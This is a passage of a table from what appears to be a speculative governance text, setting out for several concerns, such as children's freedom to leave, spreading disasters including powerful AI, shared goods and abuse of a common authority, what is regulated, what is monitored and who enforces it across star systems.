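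| Children | What every child learns about life elsewhere | Schools, and whether young adults can really leave | Outside teachers, with the courts as a backup |
| Disasters that spread | Banned experiments, and any cap on resources | Powerful AI and large concentrations of energy | Guards in every star system |
| Goods that people value everywhere | Each territory's contribution, and what the fund may buy | Payments and results | A body with the power to tax |
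| Abuse by the common authority | What it may never do, how its rules can change and when its powers end | Its weapons, spending and secret activities | The territories acting together, if they are still strong enough |
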